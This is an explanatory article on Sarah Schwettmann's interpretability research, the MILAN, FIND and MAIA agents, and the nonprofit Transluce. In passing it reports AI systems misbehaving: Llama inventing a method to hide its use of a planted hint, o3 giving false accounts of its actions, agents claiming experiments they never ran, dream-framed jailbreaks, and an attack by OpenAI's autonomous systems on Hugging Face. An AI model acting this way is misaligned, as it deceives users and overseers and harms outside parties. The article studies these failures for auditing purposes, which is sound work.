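# Sarah Schwettmann's Talks and Interviews on Automated Interpretability and Transluce, 2023 to 2025

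## Who Sarah Schwettmann is and where she has spoken

Sarah Schwettmann is a neuroscientist turned machine-learning researcher who builds AI systems that study other AI systems. She finished a PhD in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT in 2021, where she worked with Josh Tenenbaum and Antonio Torralba, then did research at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Her biography at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, lists her as co-founder and chief scientist of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. She founded it with Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who is its chief executive. The lab began work in October 2024, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's profile of Steinhardt.

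In her talks and interviews from 2023 to 2025, Schwettmann repeatedly proposes that people use AI to understand AI, because large models have outgrown what anyone can inspect by hand. When Transluce launched, its founders added that the tools for this work should be open. By late 2025 she was also arguing that overseeing a deployed system means continually measuring how close it is to failing.

### Neurons, activations and subject models

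Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained neural network and why the network behaves as it does. A neural network is a very long piece of arithmetic, arranged in layers of small units. Researchers call the units neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. In the simplest case a neuron takes in numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

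a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output, a, is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activation changes with each input. A photograph of a fox raises some neurons' activations and leaves most of the others low.

Training adjusts a neural network's weights until its final answers are good enough, and what each neuron responds to is a by-product that nobody chose. So even the engineers who built a network have to find out what its parts do. MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems* gives the example of a network that recognises animals, in which one neuron might detect the ears of foxes.

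When researchers use one model to examine another, they call the model being examined the subject model. They can study its weights and activations, which is called mechanistic interpretability, or vary its inputs and observe its outputs. Schwettmann uses both approaches. In her profile for Rising Stars (2024), an academic programme for researchers in electrical engineering and computer science, she describes her approach as covering behavioural tests of the kind common in safety and fairness work as well as "more basic, mechanistic research questions".

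### Why people cannot label the neurons themselves

A person can learn what a neuron does by running thousands of images through the network, picking out the ones that activate the neuron most, and writing down what they have in common. This is easy for one neuron but impractical for all of them. A single network can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, and MIT's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* (2024) describes vision models with millions. At five minutes per neuron, a careful annotator would need 25,000 hours, or about twelve and a half working years, to label a network of 300,000 neurons.

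A large enough team of annotators could in principle get through that, but the bottleneck Schwettmann describes in her Rising Stars statement would be harder to fix by adding annotators. She writes that answering a new question about a model takes experts an enormous amount of effort. They have to make the question precise, come up with hypotheses, build datasets that could tell the hypotheses apart, and then use the results to revise. They have to repeat the whole process for the next question. She concludes that most people who use or supply AI models lack the resources for a serious audit of them, and that applications of interpretability "are bottlenecked by the need for human labor".

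Schwettmann's research started with labeling neurons. A program that writes labels quickly will solve the problem of having so many neurons, but it will help only a little with the effort of designing and running experiments.

### MILAN

In 2022 Evan Hernandez, Schwettmann and their colleagues published MILAN (mutual-information guided linguistic annotation of neurons), which describes every neuron in a computer-vision network in ordinary English. Unlike many earlier methods, which could find only the concepts researchers had listed in advance, MILAN doesn't need a list.

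The procedure has two steps. MILAN first checks a neuron's activations across thousands of images and collects the image regions where the neuron is most active. It then looks for the description d that has the highest pointwise mutual information with that set of regions E:

PMI(d, E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The first term is high when the description fits the regions well. The second is a penalty on descriptions that would fit almost anything. Some invented numbers show the effect. Say that "dog" has a probability of 0.30 given the regions and 0.10 in general, a ratio of 3. A much narrower phrase, such as "the left side of a German shepherd's ear", might have a probability of only 0.02 given the regions but 0.0001 in general, a ratio of 200. The narrow phrase wins by a wide margin even though "dog" is the likelier thing to say. Hernandez explained the choice to MIT News in much these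 terms: plenty of neurons in an image classifier detect dogs, so the word tells an engineer very little about any one of them. (The measure has a known weakness, which is that very rare phrases can score well on thin evidence.)

The team then used the descriptions in three experiments. First, they sorted a network's neurons by the words in their descriptions, removed a few at a time, and measured the accuracy. Removing neurons whose descriptions joined two unrelated things, such as vases and fossils, reduced accuracy less. Next, they counted the neurons that responded to faces in classifiers trained on pictures with human faces blurred out, and found fewer than usual but still a substantial number. Hernandez hypothesized that some of these neurons were sensitive to particular demographic groups. Finally, they used the descriptions to find neurons that had learned misleading correlations from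 the training data. Removing these neurons raised accuracy by 5 percent on inputs that contained the misleading correlation.

The blurred-face result is probably the best evidence that the method is useful, since it revealed something that the people who prepared the training data had specifically tried to prevent. But MILAN only supplied the labels. People decided that faces were worth counting, picked the neurons to remove, and ran the comparisons. Of the two complaints, MILAN addressed the number of neurons but did little to reduce the effort of running experiments.

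There is also a limit to how far anyone should trust the labels, because MILAN describes what the image regions that most activate a neuron have in common but never makes a new image to check. If those regions all show dogs' ears against grass, the neuron may be responding to the ears, the fur, or the edge between brown and green. The description will name one of these, and nothing in the procedure can show that it is the right one. MILAN's developers reported that its descriptions were sometimes too vague, and that it guessed wrongly when it lacked the concept it needed.

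In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model write an explanation of a neuron and a second model predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. They scored each explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of notes from David Bau's research group, reports that the average neuron in one layer scored 0.147. Explanations improved slowly as the explaining model grew, but scores fell sharply as the model being explained grew. The low scores may be partly due to the predicting model, which still did worse than people at the same task. Single neurons may also be the wrong thing to describe, since the average score rose to 0.718 when the OpenAI team searched the same layer for combinations of neurons that were easy to explain. Automating the explanations was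 not enough by itself for interpretability to keep up with larger models.

When MILAN came out, Schwettmann told MIT News that the work "starts from the bottom up", that she wanted to use the expressive power of human language to describe neurons, and that she was most excited about extending the approach to other types of model. Two years later, she told Rachel Gordon for *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (2024) that existing methods for labelling neurons in vision models "have required training specialized models on human data", and that those models could do nothing else. MILAN fits that description. She still wanted a more general approach, and now proposed giving a general-purpose language model a set of tools and letting it run the experiments too. Her MIT group built a benchmark called FIND to test such agents, and then an agent for vision models called MAIA.

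### The talks and interviews

The surviving record of Schwettmann's public case between 2023 and 2025 consists of talks and press interviews, and it is very uneven. The best source is a short talk she gave at the San Diego Alignment Workshop, which the safety organisation FAR.AI held for more than 300 researchers in December 2025. FAR.AI has published the full transcript as Schwettmann's *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025). The transcript is dated 30 November, but FAR.AI's report *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) puts the event on 1 and 2 December and her talk on the first day, so 1 December is the more likely date.

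The two MIT articles from 2024 each quote a few sentences of hers, chosen by writers at her own university. They are good evidence of what she wanted a general audience to take away, but not of how she would answer a critic. Steven Levy, who wrote *Why AI Breaks Bad* (2025) for WIRED, was more independent. MIT News' *In the Media* describes his article as a spotlight on her investigations of unknown behaviours in AI agents, and Longreads had recommended it by 27 October.

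The conference keynotes are much less well documented. The NEMI schedule (2024), from the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, lists her for fifteen minutes at the start of the afternoon but gives no title. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists Schwettmann's *AI Investigators for Understanding AI Systems* (2025) as a half-hour invited talk, with a video section on the page but no abstract. The same is true of her *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. The *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025) there billed her as a keynote speaker alongside Chris Olah of Anthropic and Been Kim of Google DeepMind, which suggests she is well regarded in the field. Transluce was also recruiting through MATS for work on "scalable, end-to-end tools for interpretability and behavior elicitation", so the keynote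 was probably about such tools, but its title doesn't show what she claimed about them.

She also appeared at the education conference SXSW EDU on 5 March 2024, probably to talk about equity in AI and education rather than interpretability. The conference's speaker page lists her in a late-morning session presented by the Gates Foundation, and the only session at that hour in the foundation's programme (2024) was on that topic.

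Besides giving talks, Schwettmann has co-written research papers and *Introducing Transluce*, the letter, signed "Jacob and Sarah", that announced the lab. Her MIT group's publication page links to several of the papers, along with datasets and project pages.

| Date | Occasion | Subject or title | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | NeurIPS 2023, with Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues | FIND | Paper, dataset and project page |
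| 3 January 2024 | MIT article by Rachel Gordon | FIND and interpretability agents | Quotations |
| 23 July 2024 | MIT article | MAIA | Quotations |
| Summer 2024 | New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, keynote | No title listed | Schedule entry |
| 19 July 2025 | ICML, Actionable Interpretability workshop, invited talk | "AI Investigators for Understanding AI Systems" | Title; video section on the conference page |
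| October 2025 | WIRED article by Steven Levy | "Why AI Breaks Bad" | Article |
| 1 December 2025 | San Diego Alignment Workshop, lightning talk | "Scalable Oversight and Understanding" | Full transcript; workshop recordings on YouTube |
| 7 December 2025 | NeurIPS 2025, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, keynote | "Scalable End-to-End Interpretability" | Title; video section on the conference page |

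## AI agents that run experiments on other models

An interpretability agent is a language model with tools for testing another system. It forms a hypothesis about what the system does, runs experiments to check it, and writes a report. MILAN and OpenAI's neuron explainer worked in one shot, from a fixed set of examples. An agent chooses its own inputs, so it can look for examples that would prove its description wrong. (Transluce's investigator agents do a different job, despite the name. They search for inputs that produce a particular behaviour, and they don't explain neurons.)

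### How an agent studies one neuron

The agent starts with a guess, designs an input to test it, measures the response and revises the guess, repeating this until it is ready to report. Gordon describes an agent studying a synthetic neuron, which Schwettmann's group had built to respond to a single concept. The agent tries "tree", "happiness" and "car", and "car" gets the highest response. Many concepts could explain that result, so the agent also tests planes and boats, and concludes that the neuron responds to road transportation but not to air or sea travel. The correct answer is "ground transportation", so the agent's description is close but slightly too narrow, because it leaves out trains.

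*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), the research paper behind the article, includes the full transcript of a similar run with the two phrases reversed. The true concept was "road transport", and the agent, built on GPT-4, answered "ground transportation vehicles". On a scale from 0 to 1, "car" and "bus" both scored 0.98 and "motorcycle" 0.95, while "airplane", "boat" and "helicopter" scored close to 0. "Train" scored only 0.13. The agent had this result before writing its report but missed that it was strong evidence against "ground transportation".

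### Schwettmann's three arguments for agents

Schwettmann told Gordon that agents might "surface behaviors that would otherwise be difficult for scientists to detect". A one-shot labeller can find only what is in the examples it receives, and people designing experiments tend to test what they already suspect. An agent forms and tests its own hypotheses, so it may try something no scientist would have tried. This assumes that an agent's guesses differ from a scientist's, but language models learn from human writing, so their guesses may often be the obvious ones.

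She also argued that agents could make interpretability broader. Most interpretability procedures answered one kind of question about one kind of model, such as a vision model or a language model. General-purpose language models can reason about many subjects and use tools, so an agent built from one could be "a general interface for explaining other systems", combining results from different experiments and from both text and images. She thought agents might even discover new experimental techniques. That is a much bigger claim, because even a very versatile agent might use only tools that people wrote for it.

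She also said that benchmarks with known answers had done a great deal to make language models more capable. Interpretability had few such benchmarks, because nobody has an answer key for the neurons in a real network. FIND provides artificial functions that the researchers defined themselves, and she hoped it would speed up interpretability in the same way. The analogy works only if an agent that does well on artificial functions also does well on real networks.

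Known answers also help address the objection that the model doing the explaining is as much a black box as the subject model. Schwettmann and colleagues raised this objection themselves and concluded that outside evaluation would be vital. People can test predictions based on an agent's description of a neuron without knowing or trusting the reasoning behind it, but they do have to trust the test.

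### FIND

FIND contains more than 2,000 functions. About 1,000 work on numbers and 1,000 on strings of letters. The rest imitate parts of a language model, including neurons that respond to a concept and modules that store a relation, such as the capital of each country. Many functions add random noise, combine two rules, or make an exception to their rule for one set of inputs, for example by returning "undefined" for every country in South America.

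To make a synthetic neuron, the researchers told a language model called Vicuna to answer 1 if a word was related to the concept and 0 if it wasn't. The neuron's activation is the share of probability that Vicuna gives to 1:

s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

The agent sees only inputs and outputs. For a numeric function f, it writes code for its own version, g, which passes if the average squared error is less than a tenth of the average of f², over inputs from −128 to 128. For string functions, the researchers ran the agent's code on ten test inputs and required exact matches. A second language model, trained for the purpose, grades English descriptions by picking which of three examples fits the description. One example comes from the function and two come from other functions, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. This test is fairly lenient, since "ground transportation" would probably pass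 for "road transport" when the wrong options are about skiing or Greek mythology.

GPT-4 made the best agent in 2023, but it failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. Its code passed for 33 percent of the numeric functions and 23 percent of the string functions. Agents built on Llama 2, a weaker model, often made up a function's outputs without running it. Tamar Rott Shaham, who led the work with Schwettmann, told Gordon that agents often overlooked details where a function was noisy or irregular, probably because they took too few samples there. An auditor would want to find strange exceptions in small regions, so this counts against the hope that agents would find behaviours people miss.

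Gordon's article reports that agents did better than existing methods, but the paper's results for GPT-4 are more mixed:

| What GPT-4 had to describe | Agent choosing all its own inputs | One-shot description of supplied examples | Agent starting from supplied examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic neurons | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The ten examples supplied for each function came from lists that people had written. Two of the ten were related to the answer, which was a large hint. An agent without examples tended to try words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal very little about a neuron that responds to *The New York Times*. For synthetic neurons, good starting examples helped more than the ability to experiment.

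### MAIA

In 2024 the same MIT group built MAIA, an agent for studying vision models, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. MAIA ran on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepted images, and wrote short Python programs that called a set of tools. These tools let it retrieve the 15 images from a large dataset that most activated a neuron, generate new images from a written prompt, and edit existing ones. It could also ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe the results.

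In an example from MIT's article on MAIA, the images that most activated one neuron showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of chins and necks, so the neuron might have been responding to facial expressions, chins or neckties. MAIA tested each possibility separately. It added a bow tie to a picture of a face, a test MILAN could not have run, and the activation went up.

The researchers had MAIA describe 100 neurons from each of three vision models: ResNet-152, which classifies images; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and the image half of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. They used each description to generate images that should activate the neuron, then measured whether the images did. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three models, and were often about as good as those of human experts using the same tools.

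They also built 85 synthetic vision neurons with known behavior and asked people which of two descriptions of a neuron was more accurate. The judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73 percent of the time and to the experts' 53 percent of the time. They preferred the experts' descriptions, which covered only a quarter of the neurons, to MILAN's 83 percent of the time. It is therefore safer to call MAIA roughly equal to the experts than better than them.

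MAIA could also do other jobs when given different instructions. In one experiment, a classifier learned to recognise four breeds of dog partly by the backgrounds in its training photographs. MAIA examined 50 of the classifier's neurons and selected 22 that seemed to respond to the dogs rather than the backgrounds. A new classifier using only those 22 neurons got 83.7 percent right when the backgrounds changed, up from 73.1 percent. A standard statistical method for choosing 22 neurons reached 75.7 percent with the same data, but 86.5 percent with photographs that had balanced backgrounds.

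In another experiment, the researchers asked MAIA which pictures of labradors an image classifier was likely to get wrong. MAIA found that the classifier had trouble with black labradors, which suggests that it had learned to expect yellow ones. These experiments support Schwettmann's argument for a general interface, at least for vision models. They don't show an agent inventing a new technique, because people wrote all of MAIA's tools.

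MAIA was also prone to confirmation bias, sometimes accepting its first hypothesis when the evidence didn't support it. At other times it drew a conclusion from very few images. The fresh copy of GPT-4V was meant to reduce the bias by describing the images without being given MAIA's hypothesis, but people still had to catch mistakes. For auditing, these faults matter most when MAIA finds nothing wrong. Rott Shaham and colleagues wrote, "Absence of evidence (from MAIA) is not evidence of absence". Anyone can check the labrador result with a few photographs, but a report of no problems may only mean that the agent stopped early.

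*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a later agent from the same group that tests its own conclusions. After SAIA identifies a feature, it generates one set of images with that feature and another set without it. If the subject model's scores for the two sets are too similar, SAIA goes back to experimenting. The researchers tried it on five artificial models that each relied on two features at once, such as a bench being both wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both features in four of the five models, while a MAIA-style agent did so in none.

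SAIA also found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues say nobody had reported either behaviour before, so these findings are the best evidence here that agents can find what scientists have missed. But SAIA did worse on artificial models that went against stereotype, such as an apron detector that preferred aprons on men. The researchers suspect that biases in the underlying language model limited what the agent tested. An agent with that weakness will be least reliable on the surprising behaviours that Schwettmann hoped it would find.

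### Trusting the experiments

By late 2025, AI agents could run interpretability experiments, but it was harder to know whether to believe their results, according to Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025). Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and many of the findings can be tested by intervening on the model. Ordinary coding agents will already do this research if asked. However, Tan's group found agents that claimed to have removed part of a network and measured the effect when their code did neither. He concludes that automation won't advance interpretability unless evaluation is at least partly automated too. His group built an agent to evaluate the research, but he admits that nobody knows how to evaluate that agent.

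Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, later tested the evaluating agent on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. More than 90 percent had at least one reproducibility problem, and the human work had such problems too. The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers identified and found 51 more. It agreed with the reviewers over 80 percent of the time, while versions that couldn't run the code agreed only about 45 percent of the time. The reviewers were three of the paper's own authors, with one assigned to each piece, so agreement needs to be measured again with outside reviewers.

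Tests like FIND let researchers check an agent without relying on another agent. If researchers wrote the function, they can compare the agent's answer with the definition, whatever the agent claims about its methods. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show why using published discoveries about real models as an answer key can go wrong. The team, which included several of MAIA's developers, took six studies in which researchers had worked out what individual components of a language model do in a small task, and asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the same components.

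The agent's explanations looked competitive with the published ones, but so did those of a one-shot system that received a fixed set of experimental results. Claude had also memorised at least one of the studies and could list the components and their functions without running any experiments. When the researchers mixed scrambled data into the experimental results, accuracy stayed stable until more than 70 percent of the data was scrambled, then fell sharply. Claude was therefore using the evidence, though perhaps not exclusively. The human explanations also had faults. One study had labelled a component as attending to the previous word, but in a broader test that word received the most attention only 42 percent of the time.

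FIND avoids both problems, since researchers know exactly what each function does and can generate new ones that no model has memorised. This is a good reply to Tan for artificial functions. For real networks, Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that needs no answer key. If an agent groups two components as doing the same job, researchers can swap their weights and see whether the model's output changes. The agent's groupings did better than random ones on this test but, on average, worse than human experts' groupings in all five tasks where the team tried it.

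### Agents in 2026

Newer agents mostly study features instead of single neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers extract features with a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation pattern using only a few features. *SAGE* (2025) splits the work among four language models, which propose explanations, write test sentences, analyse the activations and review the results. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that also tests how a feature affects the subject model's output, and saves successful strategies to use on later features.

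Earlier agents needed someone to tell them which neuron to examine. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that can start from a topic. If the topic is Spanish, one agent compares activations on Spanish and non-Spanish prompts and selects the features that best separate the two. Another agent then writes several competing explanations of a feature, tests each on 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and revises the explanations.

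A revised explanation beat the original one-shot description for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the comparison favored the revisions, because each original competed against up to four of them. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would win 80 percent of the time by chance. Individual cases are more convincing. For one feature, the one-shot description was about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent worked out that the feature responded to informal French.

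### Predictive concept decoders

In December 2025 Schwettmann and her colleagues at Transluce proposed replacing hand-designed agents. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents like MAIA depend on general-purpose models not trained for interpretability. Researchers can instead train a system directly to predict what a model will do from its activations, because those predictions can be checked. The new system is specialised, like the labelling models Schwettmann had criticised in 2024, but it gets most of its training from ordinary web text and can answer open-ended questions.

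It has two parts. An encoder turns the subject model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses the list to answer a question about the model. For the activations a at one word, the encoder computes:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc give a score to each of 32,768 possible concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb converts the result into a form the decoder can use. The encoder has no access to the question, so it can't tailor its list to the answer. The decoder's only information about the original activations comes from those 16 concepts, which people can inspect.

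To train the encoder and decoder, the researchers cut passages of web text into three short pieces. The subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processed the first two. The encoder received Llama's activations from the second piece, and the decoder had to predict the third. This required no labeling, because the third piece was already the correct answer. The researchers then trained the decoder further on questions about what Llama assumed about its users.

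In one test, the researchers asked Llama for very large prime numbers and included the answers in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever mathematical method. The decoder was much better at revealing the hint. In another test, they used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. When the jailbreak presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder identified the trick 50 percent of the time, while every other method, including asking Llama itself, stayed below 30 percent.

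The short list of concepts should let people check the decoder without having to trust it. But the best results on the secret hints came when the decoder received the activations directly, without the list. On one of the other jailbreaks, removing the list more than tripled the success rate. For now, there is a trade-off between getting the most accurate answer and seeing where it came from.

The list isn't always easy to interpret, either. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues found support for the legal explanation in a concept active in 48 of 50 cases. That concept's automatic description covers legal contexts but also full stops, so the concept may have been responding to punctuation. More training data may not make the concepts much cleaner, because the improvement levelled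 off at around 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and ordinary sparse autoencoders that kept 50 features active eventually overtook the encoder.

Activation oracles are a related type of model that uses another model's activations to answer questions, without an intermediate list of concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so the subject model may be using a concept even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

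## Why she and her co-founder wanted open and independent tools

Interpretability agents reduce the work of studying a model, but the question of who should do that work remains. Schwettmann and Steinhardt addressed it in their October 2024 letter launching Transluce.

The founders' first argument is about scale. An AI system is the product of training data, internal representations, behaviour and users' interactions, and researchers still study all of these largely by hand. Transluce's founders wanted to train AI agents on this data and have the agents explain it to people, which would put the lab "on the right side of the bitter lesson". The bitter lesson is the idea in AI research that simple methods with plenty of data and computing power tend to beat methods that experts design by hand. Schwettmann had already made a similar point in MIT's article on MAIA, where she said she wanted tools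 for understanding AI to "keep pace with system scaling".

Transluce's founders wrote that companies that build AI "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety", because their commercial priorities give them a conflict of interest. A company that finds a fault just before a launch has a reason to play it down, and outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it looked for faults. The founders therefore argued that auditing tools should be open to public testing and criticism, and that third-party evaluators should be able to use them. By writing "primary", they left room for companies to test their own models too. Transluce planned to start with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and let outsiders criticise its methods. It would then help companies and governments bring their internal tests up to the same standard.

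Steinhardt had praised MAIA three months earlier in the same MIT article, which described him as an expert "who wasn't involved in the research". He said that scaling up such methods could be "one of the most important routes" to overseeing AI safely. By October he was running a lab with MAIA's co-lead, so his praise helps explain why they chose to work together but is weak evidence of what a disinterested expert would have thought.

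"Open" can mean several things here. Open code lets anyone download, run and change a tool. Open validation lets outsiders check the tool's results, which takes published data and test cases as well as code. Outside access lets people outside a company examine its model. Transluce can publish its own code and evidence, but only a model's owner can give access to a closed model. The founders' worry about conflicts of interest applies most strongly to closed models, and Transluce's own openness helps least with those.

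### The tools Transluce released

Transluce launched with three tools: automatic descriptions of the neurons in a language model, an interface called Monitor for inspecting and adjusting those neurons, and an early investigator agent that searched models such as GPT-4o for behaviours a user specified.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, covered all 458,752 neurons of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Schwettmann was one of the colleagues. They ran chat logs and web text through Llama and collected the passages that activated each neuron most. A neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs z, after passing the first through a smooth function called SiLU:

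a = SiLU(w₁·z) × (w₂·z)

A neuron's activation can be negative, so the researchers described each neuron's lowest activations as well as its highest. One neuron had high activations for "east coast" and the Eastern Sierra, and low ones for Puget Sound and the Pacific Northwest.

An explainer model read 10 to 20 passages and wrote a description of the neuron, repeating this until it had 25 candidates. The researchers scored the candidates much as OpenAI's team had in 2023. A second model, the simulator, used each candidate to predict the neuron's activations on 25 new passages, 20 that activated it strongly and five random ones. In one example with five candidates, "mentions of stability" scored 0.08, the capital letters A and B scored 0.28, and word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

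The automatic descriptions cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model. They scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for human ones, but the comparison favours the automatic method because it writes 25 descriptions and keeps the one that scores best with the simulator, which a person writing by hand can't do. Unlike MAIA, the method doesn't design new inputs to test a description, because Choi and colleagues wanted to avoid the expense of long exchanges with an explainer.

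Transluce put the code for the descriptions and for Monitor in a public repository, but the published descriptions came from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini, whose weights OpenAI keeps private. Choi and colleagues then trained a Llama-based explainer that scored higher, so outsiders could describe neurons without relying on OpenAI. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a NeurIPS workshop talk, Steinhardt presented the method as cheap and built from small open-weight models.

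### The 9.8 and 9.11 case

Transluce demonstrated Monitor on a mistake that several chatbots made in 2024, saying that 9.8 is less than 9.11. Monitor shows the neurons involved in an answer and groups them by their descriptions. For this mistake, one group was associated with Bible verses. That may explain the mistake, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model got the comparison right.

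A commenter on Transluce's letter on LessWrong, an online forum, used Monitor in the same way on another mistake, Llama's answer that the word "berry" contains no r's. Monitor showed a group of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the commenter suppressed them, Llama correctly answered that there were two r's.

Suppressing neurons gives better evidence of cause than noticing that they were active. If the answer changes when nothing else does, those neurons contributed to the original answer to that prompt. It is much less certain that the model was processing decimals as Bible verses. Each neuron's description is based on the passages where it is most active, and Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with a strong influence on a behaviour were sometimes active at lower levels, where the description might not apply.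 The "Bible" neurons might respond to any numbered sections, with the Bible supplying the clearest examples.

A question with only two plausible answers is also a weak test, because any disturbance large enough to move the model off the wrong answer will probably produce the right one. If the Bible explanation is right, suppressing the neurons should help specifically with pairs such as 4.5 and 4.12, where verse order and decimal order disagree, but make little difference to pairs such as 4.2 and 4.7, where they agree. Suppressing the same number of random neurons shouldn't produce this pattern. Open code and open validation are most useful for tests like this, which anyone with Llama's weights and Monitor's code can run.

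### Closed models and the o3 tests

Another reader asked how the tools would work on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights are private. The investigator agent only needs to send prompts and read the replies, so it can work on closed models. Monitor needs access to the model's activations, which the company would have to provide. The founders' more ambitious plan to look for cases in which "features related to deception are firing internally" but nothing deceptive appears in the output would need the same access.

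Transluce's tests of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 show that outsiders can find faults in a model without seeing inside it. In a fundraising appeal from about December 2025, Transluce reported that o3 persistently generated false accounts of actions it had taken for users. TechCrunch and Ars Technica covered the findings, so the public heard about a fault in a major new model from a source other than OpenAI. But Transluce tested o3 before its release, which required OpenAI's permission.

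### Gaming and misuse

In the same LessWrong discussion, a reader objected to open evaluation, warning that "the public will Goodhart any metric you hand over to it". Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The reader pointed out that if Transluce ran its tests as a private service instead, it would know how many attempts a company had made. This is a good reason to keep the test prompts secret, but not necessarily the method. An evaluator can publish its code, show that it works on other models, and hold back the prompts it will use next, although outsiders can't fully check the result until the evaluator releases the prompts.

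Misuse is harder to deal with. Transluce's appeal describes small, specialised models that found jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics in every frontier system the lab tested. Auditors need such tools, but someone who wants help building a weapon might use them too. In their letter, the founders promised to release Transluce's technology as open source and made no exception for such tools. Monitor is probably less worrying, because anyone who has a model's weights can already retrain it to stop refusing requests.

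### Who pays for Transluce

A nonprofit evaluator can have conflicts of interest too. Transluce was trying to raise $11 million for the year, and argued that donations would let it put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflicted with it. It also hoped to turn its earned revenue, then about 20 percent of its funding, into a sustainable business. Transluce's *Our Purpose* lists Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures among its supporters.

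According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, the lab received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. It received nothing from AI developers as organisations, and as of the update it had never carried out a paid evaluation. The policy allows paid evaluations if Transluce discloses them. It rules out funding that would give a donor editorial control, and bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

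More than a third of the money therefore came from people at two companies that Transluce might have to criticise. These donors can't dictate its findings, but a small lab would notice if they stopped giving. Evaluating OpenAI raises a different problem, because a large share of Transluce's donations came from a rival's employees. The policy covers this by requiring Transluce to disclose funding from a developer's immediate competitors and their staff. The figures leave out gifts from people who no longer worked for a developer when they donated.

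### Working inside OpenAI

In 2026 Transluce depended on companies more for access than for money. Other evaluators also needed this access. When METR (2026), another nonprofit, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before METR published it.

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors, meaning outside researchers who work within the company. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

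Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December 2026. Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. They will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, the models' unedited written reasoning, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI also approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

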